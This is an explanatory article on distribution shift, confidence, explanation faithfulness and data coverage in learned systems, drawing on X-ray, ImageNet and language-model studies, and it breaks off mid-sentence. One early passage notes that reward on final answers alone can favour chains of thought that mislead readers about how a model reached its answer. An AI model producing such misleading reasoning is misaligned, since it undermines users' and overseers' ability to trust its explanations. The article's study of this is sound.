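# Why machine learning systems struggle with novel situations and with explaining their reasoning

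## How learned systems are built, and what novelty and explanation mean

In machine learning, an automatic procedure fits a program to examples, instead of a programmer writing out the rules. The result is usually a neural network, a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. Its adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the output it gives for each input. Image classifiers, chatbots and software agents are all built this way. Two long-standing complaints are that a learned system may perform badly on something its training did not prepare it for, and that its users often cannot find out why it gave a particular output. Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, began a list of obstacles to human-level machine intelligence with these two problems, calling them adaptability and explainability.

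Both problems can arise when one hospital trains a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and a second hospital installs it. The network has to read X-rays from a new hospital, and when it flags a patient, the physician on duty may ask why. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

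### Training and what it guarantees

To train such a classifier, developers collect X-rays $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, where 1 stands for pneumonia and 0 for its absence. The network $f$ turns each X-ray into a probability, and a loss function $\ell$ turns that probability into a penalty. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. For a patient who does have pneumonia, an output of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and an output of 0.1 costs about 2.30. Training looks for weights that make the average penalty small:

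$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, and they call minimising it empirical risk minimisation. The training procedure takes a small batch of X-rays, computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The network learns which patterns of grey to respond to through this procedure, without an engineer choosing them.

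The hospital, of course, already knows the diagnoses in its archive. It wants a low penalty on future patients, that is, a low expected risk

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

where $P$ is the probability distribution from which patients and diagnoses come. Nobody knows $P$. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, a founding text of the field's statistical theory, assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution and derives a bound from that. For a classifier that answers yes or no, with probability $1-\eta$,

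$$\text{true error} < \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{h\,(\ln(2n/h) + 1) - \ln \eta}{n}}$$

Here $h$ measures the flexibility of the family of candidate functions, as the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. When the number of examples is large relative to $h$, the square-root term is small, and good performance on the archive implies good performance on new patients.

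The bound is of little practical use for modern networks, which are flexible enough to fit almost any labels. Zech and colleagues, for example, used a classifier with 6,963,081 parameters, and their three collections held 158,323 X-rays in total. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) therefore recommends relying on held-out data, examples that the developers keep out of training. After training, the error rate on these examples is a simple average, so ordinary statistics apply. If a classifier errs on 10% of 10,000 held-out cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is roughly 9.4% to 10.6%.

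Both the bound and the held-out test depend on later patients coming from the same $P$ as the archive. If patients at the second hospital come from a different distribution $Q$, neither gives a figure for the error there. Extending results from $P$ to $Q$ requires further assumptions about how the two are related, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that no algorithm can handle every possible shift without them. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) describes one way to extend the guarantee. If the hospitals are random draws from a population of hospitals, then in the limit of many draws, minimising the average loss is also the best policy for the average new hospital. But the sample size that matters is then the number of hospitals, and the classifier sent to Indiana had learned from two hospital systems.

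Zech and colleagues measured the consequence with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The network trained on both hospital systems reached 0.931 on new patients from those systems and 0.815 in Indiana. The Indiana figure is uncertain (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885) because the collection there held only 39 cases of pneumonia. Both figures come from X-rays that the network had never processed, so memorised images cannot account for the gap.

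Systems do not always fail where the guarantee no longer applies. Two of the five comparisons that Zech and colleagues made between home and outside hospitals showed no significant drop. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two newer classifiers on the NIH images, and one of them produced two results elsewhere that nobody could have predicted from the NIH test set. It ranked patients better in Hanoi than at the NIH, with an average AUC of 0.893 against 0.829, probably because the Vietnamese labels were cleaner. At Stanford it still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs reasonably well, but the cut-off score chosen at the NIH caught 0.8% of them, compared with 42.4% at the NIH.

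### From classifiers to language models

A language model is first trained the same way on different examples, in a stage called pretraining. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The input is a stretch of text and the label is the token that came next, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. The training loss is $-\ln p(\text{next token} \mid \text{preceding text})$, averaged over a large collection of web pages, books and computer code. If the collection contains radiology reports, the model must assign a high probability to "pneumonia" after a description of a lung shadow typical of it to achieve a low loss. The training distribution is the mixture of documents the developers gathered, and it is so broad that outsiders often cannot tell whether a given question lies inside it.

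A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as doing what a user wants. Developers close much of the gap with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output $y$ for a task $x$, a reward $r(x,y)$ scores it, and training adjusts the weights to raise the average reward. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a diagnosis matches a radiologist panel's. The model now learns from its own attempts, which change as training proceeds. This still assumes that tasks in use will resemble the training tasks, and also that the reward measures what people want from them. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly come from this later phase, known as post-training.

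Many current models write a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning, before they answer. The same process produces both the reasoning and the answer. The model produces a token, the software appends it to the input, and the model runs again, so each written step becomes part of the input for the next. A model that reads X-rays might describe a shadow at the base of the right lung, rule out fluid around the lung, and then name pneumonia. If the reward depends only on the final diagnosis, training favours any intermediate text that tends to precede correct diagnoses, including text that would mislead a reader about how the model reached its diagnosis.

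When training ends, developers normally freeze the weights, so every user gets the same ones. If a radiologist overrules the X-ray classifier in the morning, it will make the same mistake on the same image in the afternoon. A language model with frozen weights can still use a correction in later answers within the conversation, as long as the correction stays in its input, which is called in-context learning. Once the correction drops out of the input, it has no further effect unless the surrounding software stored it or the developers train the model again.

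### What counts as novel

In the mildest sense, a novel case is a new instance of a familiar kind. The next patient at the first hospital is new to the network but comes from the same distribution as its training examples. The theory of empirical risk covers this kind of novelty. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines local generalization as handling new points from a known distribution, given a dense enough sample of it.

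A case can also combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. The NIH collection labels 14 findings, which allows 16,384 different sets of findings in one patient, or 65,536 combinations after counting two sexes and two directions of the X-ray beam. Chapagai and colleagues trained on 76,491 images, and since most patients show few findings, most of those combinations must be missing from the training set. A network that had learned to detect each finding separately would handle the missing combinations, but one that had learned what typical whole images look like might not, even though every part had appeared in training many times.

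The most demanding kind of novelty is a task whose rule or goal is unknown at the start. Suppose the second hospital wants its X-rays sorted by an unstated criterion and supplies six films marked "accept" and six marked "reject". A new staff member would guess the criterion (perhaps image quality), test the guess on the next film and revise it. A classifier with one output per disease has no way to start. Chollet uses the term extreme generalization for the ability to handle such tasks, which "only share abstract commonalities with previously encountered situations".

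Chollet also separates what is new to a system from what is new to its developers, a distinction that matters when interpreting test results. Zech and colleagues discovered after the fact that one department at Mount Sinai stored its X-rays with inverted colours. An engineer who knows this can add a line of code that turns them back, and the network will then handle files unlike any in its training because the engineer anticipated them.

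A system can perform well in a new situation by being robust or by adapting. A robust system needs no further learning. If the classifier is robust, it works at the second hospital with its original weights and cut-offs. An adaptive system improves by using information it meets after training. It may do badly in the first week but well in the fourth, after learning from fifty corrected cases. A test that scores only first encounters does not measure this ability to adapt. Writers use these terms differently. Pearl treats adaptability and robustness as one obstacle, and Chollet uses "robustness" only for local generalization, so the same word can refer to different results. People can also do the adapting. Chapagai and colleagues recommend that a hospital reset the cut-offs on a local sample before using a classifier, which would adapt the service but leave the network unchanged.

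### What it means to explain an output

When the physician asks why the network flagged her patient, she may get an explanation that convinces her. Such an explanation is plausible, and its plausibility depends on the reader as much as on the network. Vendors often offer a heatmap, a version of the X-ray with colour over the regions that contributed most to the score. If the colour lies over the lungs, the flag looks sensible. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly heatmaps concentrated on the chest, on a scale where 1 means an even spread over the whole image. For their convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 across hospitals for both correct and wrong flags. Roughly half or more of the flags at each hospital were wrong, so a physician who trusted such maps would have accepted many false alarms.

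She may instead want to know what produced the output. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it states this, whether or not anyone finds it persuasive. In Zech and colleagues' data, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861 on the two collections combined, and a network trained to recognise the hospital from the image did so almost without error. For some patients, a faithful explanation might therefore have to include that the image looked like one from Mount Sinai. A physician wouldn't accept that as a medical reason, but the buyer of the system needs to know it. Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires an experiment on the network, such as altering the supposed cause and observing whether the score changes.

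Researchers also judge an explanation by whether it lets a person predict the system's next output, a property they call simulatability. An explanation can have this property without being faithful, and vice versa. A nurse who notices that the system flags nearly everyone X-rayed in bed can predict its output fairly well without knowing whether it responds to the portable scanner, the patient's posture or the disease. A printout of all seven million parameters and every multiplication would describe the computation completely but wouldn't help anyone predict the output for the next patient.

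### Classifiers, language models and agents

How widely a finding about novelty or explanation applies depends on the kind of system studied. The hospital studies concern fixed classifiers, which take one image, return a set of scores and do not learn during use. Researchers know which images were used for training and can change the hospital while keeping the network the same. These studies therefore give the clearest evidence on distribution shift, but much of it comes from small networks, and those of Zech and colleagues date from 2018. With a language model, experimenters rarely know what the training data contained, so it is hard to prove that a question was new. Unlike the X-ray classifier, a language model can also adapt to information in its input and write explanations. An agent is a language model, or a similar network, that acts in repeated steps, for example by ordering a second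 scan and reading the result before it decides. Its actions affect what it encounters next, and the software around the model, called the harness, controls its inputs, memory and permitted actions. A score on an unfamiliar task therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and the same model can score much higher or lower with a different harness.

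## What happens when the data change after training

How far a held-out test misleads a hospital with different patients depends on which part of the distribution has changed. The joint probability of an X-ray $x$ and a diagnosis $y$ splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The second hospital may X-ray more patients in bed with a portable scanner, although any given image is as likely to show pneumonia as before. In a label shift, the frequency of each diagnosis $P(y)$ changes while its appearance $P(x \mid y)$ does not, as when a winter outbreak brings in more patients with the usual kind of pneumonia. In a concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes. If radiologists at the second hospital diagnose pneumonia from faint shadows that those at the first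 would have ignored, the same image needs a different label. A move between hospitals can involve all of these shifts at once.

### When the disease becomes rarer

Label shift can make a system much less useful even though it treats each patient as before. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of patients with pneumonia (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those without it (its specificity). If half of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, it flags 450 of the 500 who have it and 50 of the 500 who don't, so 90% of its flags are right (its positive predictive value). If only 5% have pneumonia, it flags 45 of the 50 who have it and 95 of the 950 who don't, so about 32% of its flags are right. Overall accuracy is 90% in both cases, so a buyer who saw only that figure would miss the difference. At the pneumonia rates in Zech and colleagues' collections, 34.2% for Mount Sinai and 1.2% for the NIH, about 82% and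 10% of this hypothetical classifier's flags would be right.

A hospital that knows its own rate can correct for this with Bayes' rule. If a network trained at 50% prevalence outputs 0.9, the odds of pneumonia are 9 to 1. At 5% prevalence, the odds before seeing any X-ray are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 19, a probability of 0.32. The correction doesn't change how the network ranks patients. It is right only if pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals.

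### Reweighting the training data

For covariate shift the standard correction is importance weighting, which makes the old data stand in for the new. Each training example counts in proportion to how much more common such inputs are in the new distribution $Q$ than in the old distribution $P$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

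Portable scanners might produce 10% of the X-rays in the archive but 50% at the second hospital. If the network errs on 20% of portable images and 5% of the others, its error rate on the archive is 6.5%. Weighting portable images by 5 and the others by about 0.56 gives 12.5%, the error rate the second hospital should expect. Estimating the weights requires only unlabelled X-rays from the new site, because the weights do not depend on the diagnosis. Developers can also use these weights in the training loss, so that errors count for more on the kinds of image that are more common at the second hospital.

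If the archive contains no children, $P(x)$ is zero for their X-rays, so the ratio is undefined and there is no child's image whose loss could be multiplied by it. The method therefore assumes that anything that can appear in the new data had some chance of appearing in the old. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, call this condition overlap and list it among the method's standard assumptions. The estimate also becomes unreliable when the chance is small but not zero. If portable scanners had produced only 10 of 10,000 archived images, each would need a weight of 500, and half of the estimate would depend on ten patients.

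With language models, software computes the weights from the model's numerical representation of a text. The weights therefore cannot reflect anything the representation leaves out, or facts outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it. Two collections may then seem matched but still differ in something that affects the error. To address this, Lin and colleagues calculate how large the error could be if the missing variables had a given strength. In their experiments, training against that worst case gave better results on new data than the standard adjustment did. The developer still has to assume the strength, using observed variables as a guide, unless labels from the new setting are available.

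### A limit on the error elsewhere

What can anyone promise about a classifier that goes from one setting (the source) to another (the target) without correction? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit for two-class problems. Apart from an allowance for finite samples, the target error is at most the sum of three quantities:

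- the classifier's error in the source
- a measure of how differently the inputs in the two settings look to the family of classifiers under consideration
- the combined error, over both settings, of the best single classifier in that family

The middle quantity is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the two disagree with each other in one setting and how often they disagree in the other. Unlabelled images are enough to estimate it because it doesn't depend on the diagnoses. Estimating the last quantity requires target labels. It is large when no classifier in the family does well in both settings, which can happen under a strong concept shift. In that case, there is no reason to expect a good result from training on the source alone.

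For a flexible network, the bound is often too loose to be useful. Zech and colleagues used a network to recognise which hospital an image came from. That network and a classifier that always answers "no" disagree on nearly every image from one hospital and on almost none from the other. The middle quantity is then close to 1, so the bound allows a target error of 100%. The theorem identifies conditions under which a transfer should succeed, but measuring the actual error requires collecting new data.

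### What the measurements found

New data can differ from the original data even when researchers carefully try to match them. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that served for years as the main test of image classifiers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images using the same photo-sharing site, uploads from a similar period, and crowdworkers with nearly the same instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across classifiers spanning roughly a decade of research, and the best one went from 83% to 72%. Sampling error could explain about one point. If years of tuning on the old test set had caused the drop, the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, but they didn't. The classifiers' ranking barely changed, and each point gained on the old set corresponded to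 about 1.1 points on the new one.

Recht and colleagues traced much of the drop to the choice of images. They made three correctly labelled versions of the new set, which differed in the average share of crowdworkers who had accepted each image as an example of its class. Accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set when that share was 73%, 3.2 points lower when it was 85%, and 2.1 points higher when it was 93%.

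Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the 73% version did not match the original as intended. Recht and colleagues had used about ten workers per image, so luck affected the shares. Doubtful images were more common among the new candidates than in ImageNet, so a new image with a high share was more likely than an ImageNet image with the same share to be a doubtful one that had been lucky. With forty workers per image, the original images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop. Anzaku (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, relays another possible explanation, that the two sets differ in how many images have more than one valid label.

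Most of the drop probably reflects harder images, which is still a covariate shift, though an unintended one. These classifiers date from 2018 or earlier.

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied changes that occur in practice. They trained standard networks of the time on each of the benchmark's ten datasets, which come from fields such as pathology, wildlife monitoring and software. Six of the results are below. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for the camera traps, where the score averages over species so that rare animals count as much as common ones.

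| Task | What differs in the test | Reference score | Score under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Animals in camera-trap photos | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Genetic changes in cell images | Experimental batch | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Toxic online comments | Worst-served demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
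| Completion of computer code | Code repository | 75.4 | 67.9 |

A lower score at a new site might only mean that the site has harder cases. For the cell and satellite images, Koh and colleagues checked this by adding some data from the new setting to the training set and testing on the same kind of images as before. The networks trained this way produced the reference scores for those two tasks, so the images themselves were not too hard to classify. The tumour comparison is weaker because its reference score comes from slides from the training hospitals, and because the score at the new hospital varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

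Koh and colleagues chose datasets for the WILDS benchmark because they showed large drops in performance when the data changed. They also tried datasets that did not, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations and sentiment classification of Yelp reviews across users and years. WILDS therefore shows how large the drops can be, but not how often they occur.

The debate has since shifted to how far to trust published accuracy figures. In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O’Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that no test set for an open-ended task can contain all the variation a system will meet. Their article, an opinion piece in *PLOS Biology*, presents no new measurements. Its most striking example is a 2020 study of a network trained on over 3 million camera-trap images from 18 projects across the United States. The network was about 97%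 accurate on images from those projects, but its accuracy fell to as low as 36% on other collections from the same region. The 36% figure is the worst of several results, but it shows that a large and varied training set can leave gaps.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray call most measures of transferability "severely misleading" outside tightly constrained uses. This seems too strong for comparisons between models, since the ranking of ImageNet classifiers barely changed on Recht and colleagues' new test. But that test used a very similar task and the same measure of success. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray cite a study of bird flocks in which the models with the best machine-vision scores did not give the most accurate results when people checked them by hand. They want authors to publish their test images, state the conditions under which a score should hold, and offer tools that let users try a model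 on their own labelled examples.

Chapagai and colleagues' mixed results in Hanoi and at Stanford support such local testing, though they don't show that performance collapses everywhere. *Generalization of biological foundation models requires prospective validation across contexts* (Gillenwater and Greene, 2026) proposes a stricter check for large pretrained networks in biology. Developers would publish predictions for new laboratories, donors and tissues before the experimenters reveal the results, so they couldn't tune their models to the answers.

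### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A hospital could live with more errors if the network became less confident on the patients it was likely to get wrong. Ordinary training gives no assurance of that. In the last step of a typical two-class classifier, the network adds up the features it has detected into a score $z$ and converts the score into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score $z$ of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, a score of 4 gives 0.98, and a score of 10 gives more than 0.9999. If an unfamiliar scanner doubles the strength of the features used to compute the score, $z$ can double from 2 to 4, raising the probability from 0.88 to 0.98, although the image contains no additional evidence of disease. Training penalises misplaced confidence only on the training examples. On other inputs, the output is whatever the fitted function yields. A classifier that must divide a total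 probability of 1 among pneumonia, tuberculosis and healthy lungs will do so even for an X-ray of a knee.

Confidence can also be wrong on ordinary images. In the label-shift example, an output of 0.9 should have been 0.32. Good accuracy in a new setting does not guarantee reliable confidence there either. *Prediction transfer does not imply reliability transfer in single-cell foundation models* covers ten pairings of datasets with large networks pretrained on measurements of individual cells. Estimates of trustworthiness varied widely in how well they carried over to a new biological context, and predictive performance alone was not enough to tell where they would hold.

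Out-of-distribution detection is a separate check that scores how unfamiliar each input is. The score may be based on how low the network's highest predicted probability is, or on how far its internal activations for the image are from those for the training images. Developers set a threshold, for example one that flags 5% of familiar images, and a person reviews any image that scores above it. The check can stop a knee X-ray, or a file with inverted colours, before it gets a diagnosis.

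An out-of-distribution detector cannot notice a pure concept shift, because the images are the same as before and only their correct labels have changed. In a label shift, each X-ray also looks familiar, and only statistics over many patients can reveal the change. A detector that uses the classifier's own activations will also miss any difference that the network has learned to ignore. Classifiers can be right about unfamiliar images, so a strict detector might have rejected the Hanoi images on which the classifier did well. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray point to a comparison on six medical imaging datasets in which better out-of-distribution performance did not bring better detection of mistakes on familiar data. When unfamiliar images are rare, most alarms can be false. If 1 image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, fewer than 2% of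 its alarms will be correct.

### Training methods designed for shift

Detection only sets cases aside, so researchers have also looked for ways to train a classifier that is robust from the start. Most of these methods use data from several settings, such as hospitals, and take into account which setting each example came from. Ordinary training pools all the examples without using that information. CORAL penalises differences between settings in the mean and covariance of the network's internal features. Invariant risk minimization looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every setting. Group DRO gives extra weight to the setting with the largest loss.

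Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared ordinary training with eight methods meant to help networks handle new settings, all under equal conditions. The test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets. In one, a network might learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons and then classify sketches. The researchers held out each setting in turn, tried 20 combinations of training options per method, used three rules for choosing among the results, and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total. When they chose the options using held-out data from the training settings, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the best method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training's average by more than one percentage point under any of the three rules.

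Earlier publications had reported larger gains, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that weak baselines were part of the reason. Their version of ordinary training used a larger network, more varied distortions of the training images and careful tuning. Some earlier authors had also not explained how they chose their options, so they may have used the test data. More fundamentally, every method assumes that something stays constant between settings, and nobody can verify this for a setting without data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would find it easiest to label a few.

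Koh and colleagues tested the same three methods on WILDS and got similar results. On the tumour slides, all three scored below ordinary training. The one clear exception was the toxic comments, where Group DRO raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 56.0% to 70.0%. Extra weight can help a group like this one, which was present in the training data but in the minority.

Newer methods, including SWAD and MIRO, have since set records on DomainBed, according to *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), and *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports beating the previous best by 0.7 points on one dataset and 1.8 on another. Ordinary training has improved too. Teterwak and colleagues updated its starting weights, optimisation and tuning and called the result ERM++. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) quotes their finding that ERM++ outperformed all recent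 methods on DomainBed. The ranking of methods also changes with the rest of the training procedure, according to the account of ERM++ in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026). A lead of a point or two is therefore weak evidence for the idea behind any one method.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* proves that when the relation between inputs and labels differs from one setting to another, a method that is given the setting can do strictly better than one that pools the data. For example, two hospitals might have different standards for calling a shadow pneumonia, and a single pooled rule would have to compromise between them.

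Much of this evidence concerns relatively small image classifiers. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses ResNet-50, a network about ten years old. Much larger networks pretrained on broad data do well on such tests, but *Domain-Aware Pruning* cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that found this success is often an "illusion" caused by data contamination. A network pretrained on images from the web has very likely been trained on sketches, so sketches are not new to it even when the benchmark's own are withheld from training.

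## How performance follows what the training data covered

For systems pretrained on much of the web, asking how well the training data covered a case is often more useful than asking whether the case is strictly new. Training data covers an instance if it contains many similar inputs. It covers a fact if the fact appears in it, and some facts, such as the markings of a particular snake, cannot be worked out from anything else. It covers a skill if it contains enough examples for the system to learn a general procedure, such as how to multiply numbers it has never processed. Research on reinforcement learning also uses "coverage" to mean the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of many attempts, a measure called pass@k below.

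### Missing instances and rare facts

A system can appear to have mastered a skill and still fail on kinds of cases missing from its training data. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model from scratch on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The training data consisted of a million random boards, each written as a string of tokens along with the moves a solving algorithm made. The trained model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, which it could not have memorised because more than ten trillion boards exist. Yet it failed on a board one move from the solution and on one already solved, and it gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

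People find boards within 20 moves of the solution the easiest, but only about one random board in three million is that close, so the million random boards used to train the model probably included none. This example of a tiny single-purpose model shows how such a failure can happen, not how often it happens in large systems.

For facts, the most detailed count comes from Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They studied CLIP models, which learn from captioned web images to score how well a text fits an image, and image generators trained on similar data. A CLIP model can sort photographs into categories given only the category names. Developers call this zero-shot classification, because the model gets no labelled examples for the task. Udandarao and colleagues listed 4,029 concepts from 27 test tasks and counted the training pairs in which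 both image and caption contained each one, across collections of 3 million to 400 million pairs. Accuracy followed the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10}(\text{number of training pairs with the concept})$$

If $b$ is 10 percentage points, going from 100 pairs to 1,000 adds 10 points, and the next 10 points require 9,000 more pairs.

A concept with many training pairs is also more likely to have near-copies of the test images among them, which could produce the same curve. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues analysed models trained on a collection of 200 million pairs after removing the 50 million most similar to the tests. Accuracy dropped substantially, but it still rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs per concept. They also assembled a test of 290 concepts that were rare in every collection, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. Forty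 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on this test than on ImageNet. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since a wormsnake is harder to tell from other snakes than a teapot is from other kitchenware.

### Probable answers and common tasks

How often a task appears in training data can affect performance even when the task has a fixed rule and requires no facts. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 13 places are over 100 times more common in web text than shifts of 12, although the two are equally hard to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a 13-place shift, but when the same sentence was shifted 12 places, it produced a fluent sentence about the apocalypse.

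Accuracy also depended on the probability of the answer. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. Training to predict the next token explains why. Suppose the cipher text, imperfectly processed, favours an odd sentence over an ordinary one by 10 to 1, but the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times more common in the training data. The combined odds then favour the ordinary sentence by 100 to 1, even though the odd one is correct.

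These models have since been superseded, and the gap between common and rare tasks was already smaller in the next generation. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason in a chain of thought. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), whereas older models had done far worse with second letters, the rarer task. The gap returned when the tasks got harder. For example, o1-preview was better at sorting words that all began with "i" into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

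The probability of the answer still had a large effect. Cipher accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The model also wrote longer chains of thought for unlikely answers. McCoy and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning can reduce this sensitivity to probability but may not remove it. Their results date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

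### Contamination and altered problems

Coverage becomes a problem for measurement when the training data contain the test itself. People post benchmark questions online, often with worked solutions, and developers then collect those pages for pretraining. A model can reproduce a leaked answer without being able to solve the problem. If a share $c$ of the questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, while its accuracy on the rest is $a$, its score is

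$$c + (1-c)\,a$$

A model with a true accuracy of 60% would score 72% if 30% of the test questions had leaked into its training data and it answered all of those correctly. Held-out test sets do not prevent this, because developers no longer know which questions were absent from the training data.

One remedy is to alter the problems so that a memorised answer becomes wrong. GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps, was for years a standard test of reasoning in language models. GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, generated variants of GSM8K problems and became the best-known early test of this kind. Like the first cipher experiments, it tested models that have since been replaced, but researchers still use the method.

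Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) automated the alteration of numbers in word problems in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, for a total of 72. A language model expresses the solution as a formula, $x + x/d$, and software checks that the original numbers give the original answer. The model then proposes modest new numbers, such as $x = 30$ and $d = 5$, and the software computes the new answer, 36. Finally, the model lists the wording changes, such as "half as many" to "a fifth as many", and the software makes them.

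Barker and colleagues applied this to problems that GPT-OSS, the strongest of the three models, had solved in their original form. They also used MAWPS and MultiArith, two collections of shorter, more regular problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the full original sets and on the altered problems.

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, altered | MAWPS, original | MAWPS, altered | MultiArith, original | MultiArith, altered |
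|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83 | 81 | 88 | 97 | 96 | 98 |
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81 | 74 | 94 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94 | 88 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |

Barker and colleagues report drops of 12 to 26 points on GSM8K, measured from 100% because GPT-OSS had solved all the source problems. The other two models may not have solved them all, and even GPT-OSS might have missed some on a second try at the original wording. But choosing problems that GPT-OSS could solve makes the altered set easier than the full one, which probably explains why DeepSeek-R1 gained 8.2 points on MAWPS. All three models still scored 2 to 7 points lower on the altered GSM8K problems than on the full set. This suggests that changing the numbers does hurt performance, though by less than the reported drops. Some of the decline could come from faulty rewrites that passed the automatic checks,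 which kept only 732 of 1,885 GSM8K problems.

If a model does worse on altered problems, that does not prove that test questions leaked into its training data. McCoy and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32 but made mistakes when the numbers were changed to 7/5 and 31. The first calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common on the web, so the model could have learned it there without seeing any test questions.

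### Whether chains of thought transfer

Experimenters can rule out contamination by controlling everything a model learns. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this by training language models from scratch on letter strings and two operations. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so NCCYR becomes CCYRN. The training tasks applied two operations in a row, with the intermediate string written out as a chain of thought.

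The model got every chain of thought and answer right on pairs of operations from the training data. In another experiment, the training data included the letter shift applied twice and the shift and rotation combined in either order, but never the rotation applied twice. The model scored 0.01% on that pair, although it had been trained on rotation in the mixed pairs. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data and fails when the test data differs even moderately from it.

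They support this with a bound on the average loss in use:

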